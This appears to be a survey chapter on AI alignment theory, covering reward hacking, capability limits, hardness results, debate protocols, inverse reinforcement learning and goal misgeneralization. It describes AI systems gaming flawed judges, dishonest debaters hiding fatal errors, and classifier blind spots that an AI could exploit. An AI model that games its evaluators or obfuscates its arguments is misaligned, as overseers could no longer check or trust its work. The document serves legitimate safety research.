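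Having the judge think longer does not reliably replace collecting more judgments. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they grade do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model is optimized against them. Retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. An overseer with unlimited time could compare every answer, so the AI could exploit only the overseer's own errors of judgment. Part of the overoptimization problem therefore exists only because of limits on the overseer's resources, not the AI's.

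Optimizing a flawed score does not always do harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. Even a small change can do harm, though, if the score has a serious error close to where the model starts. In a case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting how far a system moves reduces the risk only if the errors in its score are mostly far from where it starts.

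Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the case for limits to much more capable agents. They consider agents evaluated only by outcomes, under a fixed objective, and assume that almost all the outcomes these agents could bring about are far worse than the present. Random behavior is still safe, because reaching an unusual outcome takes skill. At an electricity company, a coding agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, while an extremely capable one could rearrange the grid to score well on a flawed measure of outages. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and produces better outcomes than having no AI.

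The proof shows that a good limit exists, but developers would still have to find it and keep to it as their systems improve. Some current systems may be safe because of limits that nobody chose. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR judged that catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, and gave the models' limited capability as its main reason. Unlike a quantilizer's *q*, which stays where its designer sets it, this protection weakens as models become more capable.

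## Theory: problems solvable in principle but too costly in practice

An agent can have all the information it needs to find a good solution but not enough time to find it. Suppose the hospital wants a staff roster that obeys several hundred rules of the form "Ana works Monday, or Ben is off Tuesday, or Cara works Friday". With 100 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible rosters. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Better methods skip most of the rosters, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every set of rules as the number of decisions grows.

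Complexity theory studies how the time, memory or communication a task requires grows with its size *n*. *Polynomial* time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If the time is *n*<sup>3</sup>, doubling *n* multiplies the time by 8. *Exponential* time grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so adding 1 to *n* doubles the time. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time.

A complexity theorem can separate whether a solution exists from how much data it takes to identify it and how much computation it takes to find or check it. To prove that a task is hard, theorists have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a single fast algorithm proves that the task is easy. They rarely manage to prove hardness directly. More often they show that a fast algorithm for the task would also solve another problem they assume to be hard, or that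 no algorithm of a certain kind can succeed.

### Robust classifiers that efficient learners cannot find

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier mislabel it. If a classifier checks an AI's plans, such errors are one kind of blind spot the AI could exploit.

Let *f* give the correct label for each input and let *h* be the trained classifier. If an attacker can make any change *z* up to size ε, the classifier's robust error is

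$$P\big(\text{some } z \text{ with } \|z\| \le \varepsilon \text{ makes } h(X+z) \ne f(X+z)\big)$$

where *X* is a random input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four reasons why this error might stay high. There may be no robust classifier, training may need too much data, finding the classifier may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. People seem to recognize pictures robustly, which is evidence against the first explanation.

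They also argue against the second by proving that a learner with unlimited time needs relatively few examples. Suppose there are 2<sup>1000</sup> candidate classifiers, one of which nobody can fool. A candidate that an attacker can fool on at least 10% of inputs passes a test on *m* random examples with probability at most 0.9<sup>*m*</sup>. With 6,700 examples, the chance that any such candidate passes is below one in 100,000. But this learner has to test about 10<sup>301</sup> candidates.

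Their main theorem describes a task where computation is the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Each input is a long list of numbers. One number encodes the label, but its magnitude is so small that a slight change can reverse it. The two classes are also far apart along a few randomly chosen directions in the space of the other numbers. A simple classifier can quickly learn to use the first number, but a robust one has to find the hidden directions. This is hard because many of the averages a learner might compute along them match those of random noise.

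The proof covers learners in the *statistical-query model*. Such a learner sees only averages, not individual examples. Each query asks for the average of some quantity over all inputs and their labels, such as the share of scans that are both bright in one corner and labeled healthy, and the answer may be off by up to τ. An ordinary learner needs about *T*/τ<sup>2</sup> examples to simulate *T* queries, or 10 million for 1,000 queries with an error of 0.01. According to Bubeck and colleagues, most known learning algorithms fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. They prove that any learner in the model needs exponentially many queries to become robust even to tiny changes, and that exponentially precise answers do not help.

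The model excludes some algorithms, such as one that labels each input like the most similar training example. A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), covers every polynomial-time learner by adding an assumption from cryptography. The learner must distinguish random strings of bits from strings made with a secret key, which is a pair of large prime numbers. A classifier that contains the key is fast and tolerates changes about as large as the strings. The number of examples needed to identify the key grows only in proportion to its length. But an efficient learner can do little better than guess unless there is a fast way to solve the quadratic residuosity problem, which is, roughly, recognizing square numbers in a kind of clock arithmetic. As before, adding one number that faintly reveals the label makes the ordinary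 task easy but leaves the robust one hard.

By the resource test, both tasks create a resource-only problem for the trainer. With the same data and unlimited computing power, the trainer would find the robust classifier, but with a realistic amount of computing power it gets one that does well on ordinary inputs and fails when someone changes them slightly.

Both tasks are designed to hide the robust signal, but natural data may not hide it. People learn to recognize objects without enormous computation, so everyday pictures are probably easier than these constructions, although evolution may have done some of the computation in advance. In 2018, the best defended classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, was right less than half the time when an attacker could make changes on the order of 1%, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95% on unaltered pictures. A computational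 barrier would explain this gap, but so would an algorithm that no one has found yet, or networks that represent too many features with too few neurons.

### Agreeing on a goal

People and an AI may also fail to share a goal because comparing their views takes too long. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation:

1. *N* agents, some human and some AI, want to agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to every state a task could be in, and there are at most *D* states.
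2. The agents start with different probabilities for the states. Each can tell some states apart but not others.
3. They take turns announcing the score they expect. A surprising announcement lets a listener rule out some states.
4. They agree when their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

Everyone is honest, rational and cooperative. If the agents also have unlimited computing power, the number of messages they need is at most a constant times

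$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

Suppose a doctor and an AI want to agree on how urgently patients need a scan, and 40 yes-or-no facts describe each patient. There are then 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible states. For two agents and one objective, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) simplifies the bound on the number of messages to *D* + 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>), where *D* is the number of states. With ε and δ both 0.1, the second term adds only 10,000 messages to the 1.1 trillion from *D*. At one message per second, the conversation could take about 35,000 years.

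The large term comes from the agents' different starting probabilities. Each surprise splits a group of states that a listener could not previously tell apart. After enough splits, the agents' beliefs must be ones they could have reached from the same starting probabilities, but this can take a number of splits proportional to *D*. Agents that share their starting probabilities can skip this stage.

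Bounded agents face a further cost because they can't calculate what another agent's message implies. In Nayebi's protocol they estimate it by sampling possible states and simulating how the conversation would go in each. The simulated conversations branch at every message, so the bound contains a number *B* raised to a power of at least *N*<sup>2</sup>*D*. With ε at 0.1, *B* is at least 400. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bounds for the doctor and the AI are:

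| Agents | Starting probabilities | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Shared | 10,000 messages |
| Unbounded | Different | 1.1 trillion messages |
| Bounded | Different | A number of steps with more than 11 trillion digits |

Unlimited computing power would remove the overhead in the last row, but the agents would still have to exchange the trillion messages. The barrier therefore comes partly from limits on computation and partly from limits on communication.

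These figures show how much communication is enough, but a better protocol might need far less. Nayebi's lower bound for all protocols is proportional to *MN*<sup>2</sup> log(1/ε) bits and does not contain *D*. For the doctor and the AI, that is about 13 bits before constant factors. Nayebi proves a lower bound that grows with *D* only for protocols in which each bit changes the listener's odds by a limited factor and the agents first settle on shared probabilities in a particular way.

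The general lower bound does grow with the number of objectives. If each of the trillion states needed its own objective, even unbounded agents would have to exchange trillions of bits. Nayebi concludes that developers should give AI systems a few widely shared goals instead of trying to encode all human values. In a summary of this work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi calls the number of values the more fundamental bottleneck and expects it to be small for many uses, such as writing code.

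Nayebi also argues that bounded agents cannot avoid reward hacking everywhere, because they learn about states by sampling and miss the rare ones. An agent needs about a billion samples to encounter a one-in-a-billion state. Nayebi proves that the required number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of states, *D*, but the proof uses a disagreement about a state with a probability of around *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>. With a trillion states, such a disagreement would hardly affect any expected score. The argument is more convincing for rare states that are likely to occur at some point in a system's use. For these, Nayebi recommends deliberately testing the situations where mistakes would do the most harm.

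Real tasks often have structure that the worst case lacks. If the 40 facts were independent, an agent could draw a sample patient in 40 short steps, even after learning some of the facts. An AI trained mostly on human writing may also start with probabilities close to people's. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying why agreement can take so many resources than for predicting how many a particular model would need.

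### Debate before a judge with little time

Even when people and an AI agree on a goal, people may be unable to check whether the AI's work serves it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue by taking turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose one AI, Alice, reports that a calculation with a trillion steps found no leak in the hospital's software update. Another AI, Bob, disagrees. Alice states the calculation's result at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which half. They repeat this process on that half, and after 40 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can use debates of this kind to settle any problem that a computer can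 solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

The proof assumes unbounded debaters, so Bob can always find the half with the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

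A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. An honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also factor the number.

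Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize this trick. They had less success with the physics debates, where the dishonest side used a more general method. It picked a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It then took that subclaim as given and added another of the same kind. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims are all true only about once in a thousand times, even though each looks plausible.

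An honest argument can also need many steps, so length does little to help the judge spot a dishonest one. Checking steps at random also helps little. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 steps finds it 1% of the time, and otherwise the dishonest argument looks as sound as an honest one. The opposing debater could find the error with unlimited computing power, and the judge could read every step with unlimited time, so obfuscation is a problem for each of them only because their resources are limited. Obfuscation has also appeared in debates between people about ordinary questions, which is stronger evidence than a worst-case construction.

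### Repairs and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice writes out her whole argument first, so she can't invent new subclaims as she goes. Bob reads it and points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires, and wins even against an unbounded opponent.

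This works only if a person could in principle check every step of the argument and the AI can write it down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts often know something from experience, without an argument that a layperson could follow, as a radiologist may when recognizing a tumor.

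The protocol also allows for human judgments that vary. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. To limit how much small errors can add up, the theorem assumes that changing every such probability by up to *x* changes the chance of the final answer by less than *Kx*, for some number *K*.

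The number of human judgments then grows with *K*<sup>2</sup> but not with the length of the argument. In the published protocol, the judge needs 192*d*<sup>2</sup> log 100 judgments of the disputed step, where *d* is 150*K*, or about 20 million judgments for *K* = 1. Constants in proofs are often much larger than they need to be, but even a number of judgments that doesn't grow with the argument's length may still be too many to collect in practice.

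In *prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*), Alice again argues in stages, but Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

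Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next stage, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice is rewarded only for correctly identifying an error in Bob's estimates, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from both Bob and herself.

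The same defense makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, since Bob can express small doubts about many true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest ρ. When a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly herself.

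If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even when it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule would exclude many mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step is fatal. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper. It is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> for an argument with *d* levels, or about 1/16,000 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 6. Bob's computation grows quickly too, because it includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims at each level, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. An early version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

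Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that both designs need two equally able AIs, and that at least one must be truthful. They use a single untrusted AI and a judge who asks it questions and checks a few of the human judgments it relies on. Their method works if the conclusion would stay the same with a small fraction of those judgments wrong. In their most efficient protocol, a conclusion that tolerates errors in 1% of the judgments needs 100 checks, up to a constant factor. They also cite a proof that no single-AI method of this kind works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgment, the judge has to check them all.

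All three repairs are therefore most useful when judgments are fallible but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any one judgment. A review of many medical studies may fit. The hospital's update is a harder case, because one bad line among a million can leak the records. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking a program's author for many overlapping tests, so that the case for its safety doesn't rest on any single test. They also report that experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some gains in accuracy on standard datasets. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that real arguments can be made stable enough, which the theorem assumes.

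### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hardness results are only as secure as their assumptions. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no decisions. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that needs only about

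$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input.

Many theorems had assumed ETH. One concerned the search for *k* people in a network who all know each other. Trying every group of *k* people takes about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps in a network of *n* people, and under ETH no algorithm could do much better. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that such conclusions may still be true, but they have lost this support. The alignment results do not depend on the hypothesis:

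| Result | Main assumption | Depends on ETH? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of robust learning, 2018 | The learner uses only statistical queries | No |
| Cryptographic version | The quadratic residuosity problem has no polynomial-time solution | No |
| Agreement bounds | The agents follow the rules of the conversation | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | People could check a complete written argument | No |
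| Prover-estimator debate | The honest side has a stable argument it can answer for | No |
| No much faster search for *k* mutual acquaintances | ETH | Yes |

The cryptographic result is the only one of the five alignment results that assumes a specific problem is hard, so a discovery like the new 3-SAT algorithm could overturn it. But overturning it would take a polynomial-time algorithm for quadratic residuosity, and the 3-SAT algorithm is much slower than polynomial time. Fortnow adds that the 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up every related problem, because translating some of them into 3-SAT, such as the traveling salesman problem, creates so many extra variables that the advantage disappears.

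The refutation will not help the hospital with its roster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Theorems about growth rates can also make a manageable task look infeasible. A task that takes 2<sup>*n*/1000</sup> steps is exponential, yet with 10,000 variables it needs only about a thousand steps. To learn whether a computational barrier affects a neural network of a particular size, researchers have to measure how its failures change as they give it more computation.

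## Theory and small studies: learning values from people who cannot think everything through

A chess player takes a pawn with the queen, and four moves later the opponent traps the queen and wins. Most people watching would conclude that the player missed the trap. An AI that assumed perfect play could not conclude this, so it would look for a goal that made the capture the best move and infer that the player wanted to lose.

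*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's goals from their choices. It appeals to alignment researchers because people find their goals hard to write down but act on them all the time. A program can treat the capture as a habit if it only predicts the player's moves, but to coach the player it has to determine whether the capture was a mistake.

### The noisy-choice model

The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action *a* is

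$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(a)\big)$$

*Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, meaning how well it serves the person's goal on average. *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If *β* is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning after a quiet move and a 10% chance after the capture, and *β* is 4. If the player wants to win,

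$$P(\text{capture}) = \frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+e^{2.4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

A player who wanted to lose would make the capture 88% of the time, so seeing it once raises the odds that the player wants to lose by a factor of about 7. Very few people play chess to lose, so a sensible observer still concludes that the capture was a slip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the model from the economist Daniel McFadden's work in 1974 to current methods for training language models on people's preferences.

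In the model, mistakes are independent accidents, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. A player who always looks three moves ahead will fall into a four-move trap in every game. After seven games, the odds have shifted by a factor of *e*<sup>14</sup>, or about 1.2 million. Even an observer who began with million-to-one odds that the player wants to win would now think it more likely that the player does not. Lowering *β* would not help much, because the model would then predict frequent mistakes in positions that need only two moves of foresight, which this player handles well.

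Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the fault to the noisy-choice model's formula, which includes the true value of an action but not the effort of discovering it. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. The model cannot explain this change, because every route is worth as much as before.

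### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

An AI could try to infer both what a person wants and how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation cannot determine both. They describe a person by a goal *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any goal into behavior. They assume the AI knows the behavior π = *p*(*R*) perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to recover *p* and *R* from it.

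For any behavior and any goal, some planner connects the two, since a planner may produce the same behavior whatever the goal. All the explanations below fit every move the chess player makes:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Win | Looks three moves ahead and picks the best move it finds |
| Lose | Looks three moves ahead and picks the worst move it finds for its goal |
| Make exactly these moves | Always does what it values most |
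| Avoid exactly these moves | Always does what it values least |
| Nothing | Makes these moves regardless |

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the player's moves, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves. The last three explanations add very little to that program. If the moves took a million bits to describe, these explanations might take only a hundred more. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not single out the sensible explanation.

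Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, and people disagree about that. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that describes the sensible explanation in one character, but they would need to know that explanation first.

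An AI that picks the wrong explanation of a person's behavior could do great harm. Without further assumptions, the person could have a goal for which the AI's shortfall, whatever it does, is at least half the largest that any behavior could produce.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Human writing is full of such judgments, so a language model can learn to imitate them. Using these judgments to decide what people want also requires assuming that people are usually right about each other's mistakes.

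Evidence about how a person reasons might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and calculate that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see her reasoning could tell the cases apart, provided they knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

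### Whose computing power matters

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the AI can predict everything the person would do. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behavior, but it is still hard for the AI to find a better way to act than the one it is learning from.

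Giving the human unlimited computing power would help much more. A player who could search the whole game would never miss a trap, so an AI could correctly assume perfect play. Some ambiguity would remain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that several goals can produce the same behavior even when the planner is known. Watching a perfect planner in enough different situations removes most of that ambiguity.

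So the AI confuses the person's goals with their planning mistakes only because the person has limited resources, with two qualifications. First, even if the person plans perfectly, the AI has to know that they do, and behavior cannot prove it. Second, some mistakes may not come from too little thinking, so more time to think might not fix them. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

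The gap in ability between people and AI may widen as AI improves. Edge's *Humans* describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that notices people have not cured cancer. The system should conclude that they cannot, not that they do not want to.

### Models with human limits built in

If an AI must assume something about how people plan, researchers can at least make the assumption realistic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, started by modeling false beliefs and temptation. Their simulated people multiply the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* is the strength of the temptation. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

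The researchers gave their model three trips by one imaginary person. Two ended at a donut store, and one took a longer route to a vegetarian cafe, avoiding a donut store on the direct route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, only 54% chose the cafe. This comparison measures the model's agreement with human judges, not its accuracy, because the imaginary traveler had no real preference to discover. Temptation is also only partly a limit on thinking, since a person with unlimited foresight would know to take the detour but would still be tempted by the donuts.

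*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explicitly models a person with limited capacity to plan. The simulated person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In a maze of locked doors, this person might use a key to get closer to a gem without noticing that reaching it takes two more keys. The AI keeps many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends them as the person moves and gives more weight to those that match the person's moves.

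In a pilot study, eight people guessed the goals behind ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, against 0.51 for a noisy-choice model. The researchers also tested how often each model ranked the right gem first, out of three, after seeing three-quarters of a simulated route:

| Model | Right gem ranked first |
|---|---|
| Limited planner | 74% |
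| Noisy choice | 33% |
| Noisy choice, given the routes in advance | 80% |

The ordinary noisy-choice model did no better than chance because it has to work out the best action throughout the maze for every goal, and it did not finish that calculation. When it was given the routes in advance, it could focus its calculation on the places that mattered, and it beat the limited planner. Its main handicap in this test was therefore the AI's own limited computing power. The limited planner also did well on routes from five real people, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time.

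Jacob and colleagues also infer how much thinking each person does, which they treat as a budget. The AI has to consider every possible budget, but it can often do this in a single run. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, so running one up to the largest budget also gives the answer for every smaller one. In a maze with five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The test favored the method, because the agents planned exactly as it assumed.

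The advantage nearly disappeared on chess games between people, where the method predicted 44.17% of moves and a rival method predicted 43.77%. The rival kept the length of the search fixed and inferred how much players relied on search rather than habit. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game, so they seem to measure something real. But every player was assumed to want to win, so the experiment did not test whether the method can tell a blunder from a wish to lose.

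Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred both goals and foresight from human behavior. In their data, 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that share one goal but look different distances ahead, and then learned which mixture of planners fits each situation. They tested each method on episodes it had not seen:

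| Method | Next action predicted, road crossing | Next action predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no goal inferred | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight improved the predictions but hardly changed the inferred goals. The goals inferred by the new method had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those from the standard method in the road task and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the new method correlated only slightly better with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Nobody knows which set of goals is closer to what the participants wanted. Plain imitation predicted their actions best without inferring any goal. Better prediction is therefore weak evidence that an AI has understood what someone wants.

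*More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person who is still learning the task and whose choices improve over time. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring this person's goals, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### When raters overlook a difference

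A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers usually applies the noisy-choice formula with the same *β* for every pair, so it reads an even split as a sign that the answers are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to see. Xing lets *β*, which now stands for attention, vary between pairs:

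$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

*P* is the chance that a rater picks the first answer, Δ is how much better that answer really is, and *η* is a bias, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose there is no bias and 55% of raters pick the first answer, so the left side is about 0.2. The answers may be nearly equal (Δ = 0.2, *β* = 1), or the second may have a serious flaw that few raters notice (Δ = 4, *β* = 0.05). More votes give a better estimate of *βΔ*, but cannot determine *β* and Δ separately.

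Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaws are obvious only next to B. A reward model has to give each answer a single score. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margin over B.

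Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. Even the best-fitting set of single scores, one per model, left 4.2% of the variation in the results unexplained, measured in log odds, when chance alone would leave about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could also come from pooling different questions and raters.

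How long people take to answer may provide some of the missing information. In another dataset that Xing analyzed, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. But a rater who never notices a flaw may also answer quickly, so response times could miss the cases that matter most for alignment.

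Helping raters notice flaws, as debate between AIs is meant to do, addresses the problem more directly. When attention (*β*) is low, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/*β*<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the raters' attention helps about as much as collecting four times as many votes.

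## Controlled experiments: wrong goals and errors from approximate training

The delivery robot learned the wrong goal, looking for blue doors, even though its reward was correct. Researchers have reproduced this problem in small experiments where they know the intended goal exactly and can change the training as they like.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. The agent made this mistake less often when more of the training levels placed the coin at random. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal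 Misgeneralization* and found that coins scattered over the last 20% of the level were enough to teach an agent to collect coins anywhere. In these experiments, both groups changed the data but not the computing power, so their results don't show whether a better optimizer would have helped.

### When a wrong goal scores almost perfectly

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when it could. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call each maze a level and distinguish two kinds:

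- **Non-distinguishing levels.** Every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are like this.
- **Distinguishing levels.** At least one best way of pursuing the proxy goal falls more than some amount *C* short of the best possible true score. If the cheese is elsewhere, for example, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

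Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* their share once the system is in use. Scores run from 0 to 1. The goal of ordinary training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average score over the training levels. A trainer with limited computing power finds only an approximate optimum, a policy whose average score is within *ε* of the best.

The first theorem covers the case where *α* ≤ ε. Some policy within the trainer's margin then pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level, and in use it falls more than *βC* short of the best true score. The proof takes one line. A policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so

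$$\text{average loss in training} \;\le\; \alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha)\times 0 \;=\; \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Suppose *α* is 0.5% and ε is 1%. Of 10,000 training mazes, 50 have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese in all 50 loses at most 50 points out of 10,000, or 0.5%, which is less than ε, so the trainer accepts it. If 90% of the mazes it later faces have the cheese away from the corner, and *C* is 0.8, it loses more than 0.72 points per maze on average.

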